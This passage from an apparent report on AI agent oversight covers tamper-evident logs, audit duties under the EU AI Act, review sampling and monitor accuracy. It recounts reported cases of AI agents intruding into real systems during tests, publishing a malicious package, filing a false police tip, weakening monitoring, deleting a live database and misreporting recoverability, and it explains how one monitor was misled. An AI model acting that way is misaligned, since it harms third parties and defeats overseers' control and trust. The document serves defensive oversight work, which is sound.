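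In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Here H is the hash function, record(i) is the content of entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose a log contains these three entries, whose hashes are invented and shortened for the example.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the crash log | 7c1e |
| 2 | Requested deletion of a backup; refused | a94b |
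| 3 | Rolled back to version 8.13 | 03f8 |

An intruder changes entry 2 to "Read the list of backups; allowed". An auditor who recomputes the chain still gets 7c1e for entry 1, but H(7c1e, new entry 2) gives 5d20 instead of a94b, so the change is visible.

The intruder could replace the stored a94b with 5d20. The second entry would then pass, but the third would fail, because H(5d20, entry 3) gives e671 and the log still contains 03f8. If the intruder also replaces 03f8 with e671, the whole log is consistent again, and the change can be detected only if someone kept a copy of 03f8 elsewhere. With a hash chain, protecting a long log therefore only requires protecting its latest hash.

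The software has to convert each record to text the same way every time, since a different order of fields would change the hash. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a fixed format for this reason and gives every record a sequence number. Its checking tool reports the first break in the chain and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong link to the previous record or altered content.

### Trees, keys, anchors and write-only access

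None of these methods is new. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and later refinements to Schneier and Kelsey and to Crosby and Wallach.

To check one entry in a chain, an auditor has to recompute every later link as well. A Merkle tree makes this faster. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)). To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the company supplies that entry, d and H(a, b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, computes the root from c, d and H(a, b), and checks that it matches the known root. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, and the auditor never sees the other entries.

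Forward-secure keys protect old entries from an intruder who takes over the recorder. The recorder attaches a code to each entry, computed from the entry's content and a secret key. It then derives the next key by hashing the current one, k(i+1) = H(k(i)), and erases the current one. An intruder who steals the current key can forge future codes but cannot reverse the hash function to recover earlier keys. If the key never changed, the intruder could rewrite the entire log with valid codes. An auditor with a safe copy of the first key can recompute every later key.

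Outside anchoring means regularly sending the latest hash or root to a place where the operator cannot alter it, such as a time-stamping service, an auditor's system or a public blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log run by the operator alone still requires outsiders to trust the operator. Anchoring reduces that need, because if the operator changes entries made before the anchor, the log will no longer match the value that others hold.

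The choice of anchor depends on who might dispute the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues built their system around a blockchain but concede that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile when two organisations have no third party they both trust. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

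A write-only identity is a credential that lets the recorder add entries to the log store but not read, change or delete them. An intruder who steals it can add false entries but cannot remove true ones. The agent should not have even this credential, and the administrators who manage the agent should not be able to delete its log. Otherwise, an intruder could use one stolen account to cause damage and erase the evidence.

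### What a valid log does not prove

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still be incomplete. In an example Zhao constructed, a company says that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes verification and contains three external e-mails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

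Zhao generalises this into a short proof that compares two possible versions of the same month. In the first, the agent sent only approved e-mails. In the second, it also sent an unapproved one that left no entry in its log. The log is identical in both versions, so any test based only on this log gives the same result for both and cannot confirm that every e-mail was approved. Signatures and hash chains do not help, because they cover only existing entries. Disproving the company's statement is much easier, since it takes only one e-mail and a complete list of approvals that does not include it.

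A valid hash does not show that an entry is true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record of Aider, a coding agent, and made its runtime write false records during 28 runs. In half of the runs, the runtime left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had changed the records after the runtime wrote them.

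The end of a log is also vulnerable. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because no later hash depends on that entry. Adding Merkle trees exposed all ten. But an intruder who controls the computer can still remove whatever the recorder has not yet copied or anchored elsewhere. At one action per second and one anchor per hundred actions, that could be the last 100 seconds of the log, which might well include the break-in. Anchoring more often shortens this period. If the recorder also sends anchors at fixed times when the agent is idle, a missing anchor can serve as a warning, as long as someone checks for it.

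### A second record

Comparing the log with a record written by different software can reveal omissions and false entries. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the runtime and the model to copy every message, and another in the agent's working environment to note every process start and file change. Their program then compared this outside record with the runtime's own. Entries missing from the runtime's record were omissions, and those found only there were fabrications or alterations.

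In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs, and the program found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. Its check for fabricated or altered content raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Its check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those records, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. A model that had the rules got 35 of 100 fabrications past them. With a one-line repair, the rules caught all 50 fabrications that the model wrote in the second of two rounds.

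People and models that read only the runtime's record did much worse. The best model detected 49 percent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the unaltered ones. Human readers, judging in groups of three, detected 37 percent. The alterations were designed to be inconspicuous, so cruder ones would presumably be easier to spot. Still, careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record, and the log may not be read at all.

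The second record also needs protection. Dai and colleagues gave its two writers separate database accounts and confined the agent to a network whose only exit led through the recorder. They also retrieved the model supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the record. A company that suspects its own administrators could make the same comparison if its supplier keeps copies.

For the release-repair agent, other systems already keep much of a second record. The deployment system keeps a history of releases, the code repository records every change, and the database can log its own queries. A nightly program could compare the agent's log with these histories in both directions. A rollback that appears only in the deployment history would show that something used the agent's account without going through the recorder. This works only if the agent has its own account, because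 in a shared account nobody can tell its actions from an engineer's.

### Measurements from two systems

Nian and colleagues argue that an investigation must establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They grade the protection of evidence from level 0 (none) through append-only storage and hash chains to level 3 (digital signatures). They support the case for better logs with three studies.

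In the first, a scanning program found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 percent involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not measure logging, so it offers only indirect support for the plausible argument that projects without basic input checks are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

In one study, Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but also 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made each call, but only part of the chain of delegation that led to it.

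The third study hid statistical signals in each agent's text to test whether investigators could manage without a log. The method assigned 82 to 87 percent of the text fragments to the right agent, but less than a quarter after the researchers stripped all agent identifiers from the text. Such reconstruction might provide a lead after a log is lost, but it cannot replace the log. All three studies used the team's own tools, and none followed an investigation from incident to verdict.

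The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues combines a structured record with a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of 100 events and blockchain anchors. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain text logging. This delay is far shorter than that of Aegis, mainly because the prototype writes locally and does not evaluate rules. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to close a batch and sign its anchor.

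The structured fields may be as valuable as the cryptography. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the policy check in a simulated attack and got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only the correct one, which would save an engineer investigating an outage from reading the other 78. The advantage could be smaller in practice, because the researchers designed both the incident and the queries, and most of the test data was synthetic.

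### Thefts that look authorised and agents that security software cannot see

A complete and accurate log may still contain nothing that looks wrong. Anthropic learned of such a case in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent could connect only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which it needed to function. Instructions that an outsider had put in a file made the agent upload other files to the outsider's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's approved address.

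A log of only the address and the outcome would show an ordinary successful call. One that also identified the receiving account could have revealed the theft, which is another reason to record full arguments. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. More detail does not always help, though. If planted text leads the release-repair agent to post customer data in the staff channel it normally uses, every field of the entry may look normal except the message itself. An investigator would have to connect the message with what the agent had read earlier, so the sample record includes that material.

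Agents can also influence each other through channels that the log does not record. *Audita*, a system described by Du and Chen (2026), makes every agent sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it acted on. This helps investigators assign responsibility after an accident. Its guarantees assume that agents influence each other only through recorded messages and that nobody steals their signing keys. Two agents that edit the same file break the first assumption unless the recorder also covers the file, and tracing data between agents is difficult in general.

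Strong isolation can also hide an agent's actions from security software. Claude Cowork originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that prevents the agent from reaching the rest of the user's files. This also kept out the software that companies install on employees' computers to detect attacks, which could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A company that isolates its agent should therefore place a recorder at the boundary or inside the virtual machine from the start, and send the entries to its security team as they arise.

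### Privacy and storage

A full log of the release-repair agent would contain fragments of customer records, internal messages and perhaps passwords that someone left in a configuration file. It would also show which engineers approved what, and how quickly. This makes the log a target for thieves and a possible means of monitoring staff. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full logging conflicts with laws that require companies to collect as little personal data as possible, but they do not resolve the conflict.

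One partial solution is to separate the evidence that an event happened from its content. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep hashes and basic details, such as the tool and the time, in the protected log and store the encrypted content elsewhere. Each event has its own key, so a company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But if a court demands the key for a whole batch, whoever holds it can read everything in that batch.

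The same separation makes deletion possible. Removing a row would break the hash chain, so the system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old rows and keeps their hashes. The chain still passes verification, and the log still shows that an event took place and what the decision was. Whether this satisfies a person's legal right to erasure depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal. A hash alone may reveal too much, because anyone can hash every possible telephone number and look for a match. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the content.

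Storage costs depend mainly on the content. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, 100,000 actions take up about 51 megabytes, which cost almost nothing to store. Copies of everything an agent reads and writes are much larger. The outside record that Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, largely because two of the agents rewrote their whole history at every step. Without those repeated copies, the ratio would have been 1.08. A company could reasonably keep the small protected entries for years and delete most of the content after some months.

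### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, a category that covers certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

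An EU amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does. A system that scores job applicants would be covered, while an agent that repairs releases for an ordinary online shop probably would not.

The Act leaves much of the log's design to the companies it covers. As Zhao notes, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular question or who should write them. It also does not require hash chains or other cryptographic protection. A company could probably comply with a log that only the agent's runtime writes, even though nobody outside could check whether it is complete. European and international standards bodies are still working on more detailed logging rules. The six-month minimum is also short for investigating intrusions, because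 a company that discovers one after eight months may already have deleted the relevant entries.

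## Who reads the log and how soon

A company has recorded an action if its log contains an entry for it. The action is reviewable if someone with access can find that entry, understand it and connect it with the rest of the run. The company has reviewed the action only when a person or a program has examined the entry and someone could act on the result. A company can keep reviewable records and still fail to review them. If the release-repair agent rolls back the wrong service, for example, the log may hold a full account of the mistake that nobody opens for months.

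### Anthropic's searches of its own records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In the runs that went wrong, Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

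The review began on Thursday 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday the review had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, and an internal research model had broken into an unrelated company's application. The earliest runs dated from April, so some of the evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months before the review found it.

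This first search relied on an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to end its task, used a password it had found to gain administrator access to a stranger's machine. It then collected more credentials, viewed one person's personal information and changed system settings.

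Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

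How reassuring this is depends on how many bad runs the search would miss. Finding all four known incidents shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the catch rate is at least 47 percent, since 0.47<sup>4</sup> is about 0.05. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. A company could measure its catch rate better by planting known bad runs among the transcripts. If the search found all of 29 planted runs, the company could be 95 percent confident of catching at least 90 percent of similar runs.

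### A false tip to the police

The wide search targeted unauthorised access to other people's systems, but an agent can also cause trouble through a public page. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A monitor that only checked the run against those instructions might have found no violation.

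Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later and nearly three weeks after publishing the results of the wide search. It told the police on 7 October. Investigators never received the tip because the website had marked it as spam, but the police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case among several that had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions.

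The police had not noticed the tip until Anthropic told them. The two victims in the July disclosures whom Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions into their systems either. A company that waits for complaints may therefore never learn what its agent did.

### An alert at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned of a serious incident of its own much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which the agents had internet access by design. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to win approval for it.

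On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring raised an alert because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the exercise started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. The team stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, so the agents had already been acting on the open internet for about three days.

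| Incident | Start | Discovery | Approximate delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 intrusion | January | August | 7 months | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| Three other Claude intrusions | From April | 24 July | Up to 3 months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | An internal review |
| Actions during the UK exercise | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | An automatic alert on network traffic |

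Both organisations had searchable transcripts, so better record-keeping does not explain the difference. AISI had a program monitoring its network as the agents worked, and the alert went to people who could stop the runs at once. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Tests run by outside partners received the least attention.

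AISI was also lucky that one of its agents used Tor, because only that triggered the alert. The agents were allowed to use the internet, so ordinary connections to outside websites would not have looked suspicious. AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the exercise could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Anthropic's tests should have been easier to monitor, because Claude was supposed to have no internet access and any connection to a public address was a sign that something had gone wrong. A simple network alarm could have exposed the misconfiguration on the first day, if someone had set one up and responded to it.

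### The time it takes to read

People could not have done Anthropic's second reading by hand. At two minutes per transcript, reading 9.2 million transcripts would take about 307,000 hours, or roughly 170 years for one full-time reader. Reading all 481 million would take about 16 million hours.

Two minutes is also too short for the runs that matter most. The 122 runs in the UK exercise contained more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 each, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. To read one run in two minutes, a person would have to read about 14 messages a second. Older runs were shorter. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 past transcripts with close to four million messages, or about 100 each. The seven Claude runs behind the four intrusions each took between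 10 and 34 hours of active work.

An ordinary company has much less to read. If the release-repair agent handles 30 failed releases a week and an engineer spends ten minutes on each log, reading them all takes five hours a week. The company can spare that time for an agent with access to its live service, and needs to choose which logs to skip only if it runs many more agents.

### What a sample can catch

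Reading a random sample is the obvious way to save time. If reviewers sample a share *s* of all runs, each bad run escapes the sample with probability 1 − *s*. All *k* bad runs escape with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The table gives the result for a single bad run, the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents, and a fault that affects a hundred runs.

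| Share sampled | 1 bad run | 7 bad runs | 100 bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 52% | Over 99.9% |
| 35% | 35% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works well for finding frequent faults, such as an agent regularly reading more customer records than it needs, but poorly for finding rare ones. Even with a 10 percent sample, reviewers would miss all seven bad runs almost half the time, and would see an average of 0.7 of them. The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every bad run they see. If they recognise only 80 percent, the effective share falls from 10 to 8 percent, and the chance of catching at least one of the seven falls from 52 to 44 percent.

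Reviewers can do better by choosing runs according to risk. For the release-repair agent, they might read every run that changed the live service, triggered a refusal or connected to an unfamiliar address, and sample 5 percent of the rest. Anthropic's first scan similarly selected the 2 percent of transcripts with signs of internet access. But this method depends on knowing which signs matter. The agent that submitted the false police tip was supposed to be visiting public websites, so signs of internet access would not have distinguished its run from thousands of harmless ones.

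### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can examine every action, but when misconduct is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Claude Code's automatic approver, for example, has a catch rate of about 83 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent. If 10 of 100,000 actions were harmful, a monitor this accurate would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 400 harmless actions.

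| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged | 8 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 99,590 |

Only 8 of the 408 alarms, or 2 percent, are real. In general, if a share *b* of actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a share *c* of the harmful ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is very small, the false alarm rate *f* matters most. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would still produce 400 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 2.0 to 2.4 percent. Cutting *f* to a tenth instead would raise that share to 17 percent.

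The monitor is still useful because it lets a reader find eight of the ten harmful actions by checking 408 actions instead of 100,000. But a long series of false alarms can dull the reader's attention, much as routine approval prompts do.

One remedy is to alert a person only after the monitor flags several actions in the same run. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.004<sup>3</sup>, or about 6 in 100 million. In practice the chance is higher, because an unusual but legitimate task can trigger the same mistake repeatedly. This rule would also miss a run with a single harmful action, such as deleting a backup, so the most serious actions should raise an alert on their own.

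### Anthropic's test of its monitors

After the intrusions, Anthropic checked whether its monitors, none of which had been running during the tests, would have caught the first three incidents. It tried the automatic approver and an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, using a Claude model followed by a second filter.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
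| Automatic approver | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed the incident | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident |

The approver did badly on the research model, perhaps because the approver's instructions were to allow normal exercises and the run looked like one. A monitor that knows the purpose of a task raises fewer false alarms, but it may excuse a real attack that resembles the task. Limited reruns suggest that Opus 4.7 would generally have given up its attack once blocked, whereas Mythos 5 often kept trying. The approver's rule of calling in a person after repeated blocks therefore matters most for a model like Mythos 5.

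The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and so treated the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

The third incident suggests that monitors should sometimes see an agent's reasoning. The research model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident otherwise, because the tool calls and results alone did not raise an alarm. A company could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

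Two other kinds of monitor did better. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block attempts to escape a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the intrusions and with such cases in mind. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three runs almost immediately, because the opening instructions described an attack exercise. Anthropic does not use these filters in these tests because they would also block harmless exercises.

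### Correct flags that people dismissed

A correct alarm achieves nothing if the person who receives it dismisses it. Anthropic found this problem when it checked its training environments, the practice tasks on which it trains its models. Automated monitors flagged environments that rewarded cheating or were impossible to complete honestly, and human reviewers had to confirm each flag. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

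These flags concerned training tasks rather than a working agent's actions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many the reviewers dismissed. Still, any team that reviews an agent's log would recognize Anthropic's situation by spring 2026, when it was producing environments faster than it could vet them and problems were arising faster than it could fix them. When Anthropic froze changes for about a month and rechecked the environments, it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use.

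Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A company could also require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck a sample. If the second person overturns many of the dismissals, the first reviewer needs more time, better information or a monitor that raises fewer false alarms.

### How much damage each form of review can still prevent

Live blocking stops an action before it takes effect, a prompt alert lets someone interrupt the run soon afterwards, and later review happens days or months after the run. For example, PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, took less than an hour to automatically remove the package that Mythos 5 published, but 15 systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

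| Form of review | What it could have prevented in this case | What it would have been too late for |
|---|---|---|
| Live blocking | Publication, and everything that followed | Nothing, if it recognised the upload |
| Alert with a response within an hour | Possibly the use of the stolen credentials | Publication and most or all of the 15 installations |
| Review months later | Further use of credentials that were still valid, and repeats of the incident | The whole attack |

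An agent that takes one action per second can take another 3,600 while an engineer spends an hour responding to an alert. For some actions even a minute is too long, as with the agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. Alerts are more useful when damage builds up gradually, for example when an agent copies customer records in small batches. In the UK case, which falls in between, the alert ended the runs, but only after the malicious code had reached the public project, where a human maintainer rejected it.

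Live blocking requires the most accuracy, because every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. If a monitor wrongly blocks the release-repair agent during an outage, customers wait longer for the service to return. Many more false alarms are acceptable in later review, where each one only takes someone some time to read. The company can therefore set the live monitor to block only clear violations and the offline monitor to flag anything doubtful.

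Later reviewers also know how a run ended, which helps because a series of harmless-looking requests may be recognizable as an attack only after the last one. Anthropic's July review came too late for the first victims, but it led the company to stop its tests the day the review began, before the open connection could cause more harm.

### What a duty to review requires

A company that wants its logs read has to make reading them somebody's job. For the release-repair agent, it could name one engineer and a deputy each week and give them time to do it. Expecting "the team" to look at the log is not enough, especially when more than one organisation is involved. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. When two organisations hold the records, each can easily assume that the other is reading them, so their contract should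 specify who reads them.

The readers also need a deadline, which should depend on how long the company can still repair damage. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, a review after 40 days may find corrupted records that nobody can restore. A weekly review would leave at least three weeks to act. The company should also finish its review before it deletes the log. If a log had been kept only for the EU AI Act's six-month minimum, its entries on the January intrusion might have been deleted by the time Anthropic found the intrusion.

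Escalation rules should state which findings in the log stop the agent immediately, who can restart it and how soon the company must tell the people affected. The duty engineer should be able to stop the release-repair agent without asking a manager, as AISI's staff stopped their runs within the hour. Anthropic took three days to contact the victims of the July disclosures and nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. According to Khaleej Times, the White House has since required AI companies to report and correct such security incidents. A reporting duty helps only if someone has found the incident, so companies also need a duty to review their logs.

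The people who read the log should be independent of the team that runs the agent. That team knows the system best and should help to explain unusual entries, but it has reason to prefer a harmless explanation, because a serious finding could halt its work. Anthropic's own account became less favourable on closer study. In July it described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which probably explains some of the change.

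Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the outside reviewers access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with them. The review runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it. The review helped before METR had read anything, because Anthropic, while gathering the transcripts, found the set its own search had missed. A smaller company could get some of the same benefit by having engineers from another team review the agent's log, as long as the agent's owners cannot overrule them or choose which runs they see.

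## Taking away the agent's power to override its limits

A duty engineer who finds something alarming in the log can stop the release-repair agent only if the agent cannot disable the stop button. Similarly, an approval gate or a monitor restrains a compromised agent only while the agent cannot change it.

### Three meanings of override

"Override" can mean a person overruling an agent, an agent setting aside a restriction, or an authorised exception in an emergency. A company should treat these very differently.

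A person can overrule the release-repair agent by rejecting a rollback it proposes, reversing one it has carried out, or stopping the run. The company should keep this power, and EU law requires it for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* obliges providers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't expressly forbid a system from changing its own restrictions, but a stop button that an agent could disable would hardly meet the requirement.

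The company should remove the agent's power to override its limits. For example, if the release-repair agent could add its own account to the list of approvers, the approval gate would still exist but would no longer protect anything.

In an emergency exception, a named person authorises a departure from a rule for a limited time, and the log records it. Engineers call this "breaking the glass", after the pane over a fire alarm. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process* lets its operations engineers bypass normal procedures in an emergency, ideally as a last resort. It asks other teams to agree in advance who may request a bypass and how the engineers will verify them.

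### What the agent must not control

Seven things have to lie outside the release-repair agent's authority.

| Limit | What the agent could do if it controlled the limit |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Give itself access to the live database |
| Approval rules | Reclassify a rollback as an action that needs no approval |
| Monitoring settings | Exempt its own runs from alerts |
| Log store | Delete entries or shorten the time the company keeps them |
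| Spending limits | Raise its own budget and continue a run that should have ended |
| Stop switch | Delay or disable a shutdown |
| Starting new agents | Start a helper under weaker rules and have it do the forbidden work |

The agent can still propose changes to any of these. It might draft a new approval rule, just as it drafts a code correction, but someone else must review the rule and put it into force.

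Monitoring settings are easy to overlook because changing them does no direct damage. According to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's own monitoring during internal coding tasks, and the company had no satisfying explanation for this.

An agent can also control a limit indirectly. If the runtime loads its approval rules from a file in the project folder, an agent that can edit the folder can edit the rules. Outsiders who write a project's settings can cause a related problem. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that Claude Code processed settings from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder, so whoever wrote them could make code run without the user's consent. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the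 user's agreement. A company can avoid both problems by storing the agent's limits where neither the agent nor the project's contributors can write.

### Why an instruction is not an enforcement point

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was in effect, which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

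The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr had repeated its instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's software checked the agent's commands against them. SaaStr had also not realised that its test version and its live service used the same database. The agent could therefore delete customer data with the access it had for ordinary development.

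An instruction in a prompt can make a violation less likely but cannot block one, so it is not an enforcement point. Repeating the instruction may lower the risk, but even a small risk per command adds up over a long task. If a model kept to a freeze in 99.9 percent of the commands that could break it, and each command were independent, it would have a 63 percent chance of at least one violation in 1,000 such commands.

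The agent later wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results, though this account is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by hand. A company should therefore get recovery instructions from a source other than the agent that caused the damage.

Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. A command from the agent to delete live records therefore fails, regardless of what the conversation contains. Users can still turn on editing and change live data by hand.

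Some risk remains because the agent can change the structure of the development database, and publishing the application applies those changes to the live one. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval. A user who clicks through the warning could still lose a column of customer records.

Replit also announced a mode in which the agent only plans and discusses. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Enforcing one would require the deployment system and the database to reject every change until a named person lifted the freeze.

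### Who can grant an exception in Anthropic's products

Designs that look equally strict can differ in who can lift a restriction while the agent is running, as Anthropic's coding agent and office agent show.

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer. Its sandbox lets it read files and write inside the project folder, and blocks network connections by default. A process with wider privileges runs outside the sandbox and decides for each command whether to enforce these limits. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can lead this process to grant an exception. The design assumes that developers can usually judge a command for themselves.

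Anthropic did not expect this of the office workers who use Claude Cowork. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, where it could see only the folder that the user had selected and a settings folder. The user's credentials stayed outside. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to run a command without these limits, so an attacker had no such process to manipulate. Two of the six isolation mechanisms would have kept working even if the agent had gained full administrator rights inside the machine. A compromised agent could still damage the selected folder, and a user could expand the agent's access by connecting it to other services.

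This strictness made Cowork fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working altogether, and the agent could not help the user find the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the software that runs the agent's loop out of the virtual machine, while the code that the agent runs stayed inside.

Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses that code can reach. This is reasonable for the code, but the original guarantee was easier to check because no outside component could lift the limits. A reviewer must now also establish what the loop can do from its new position.

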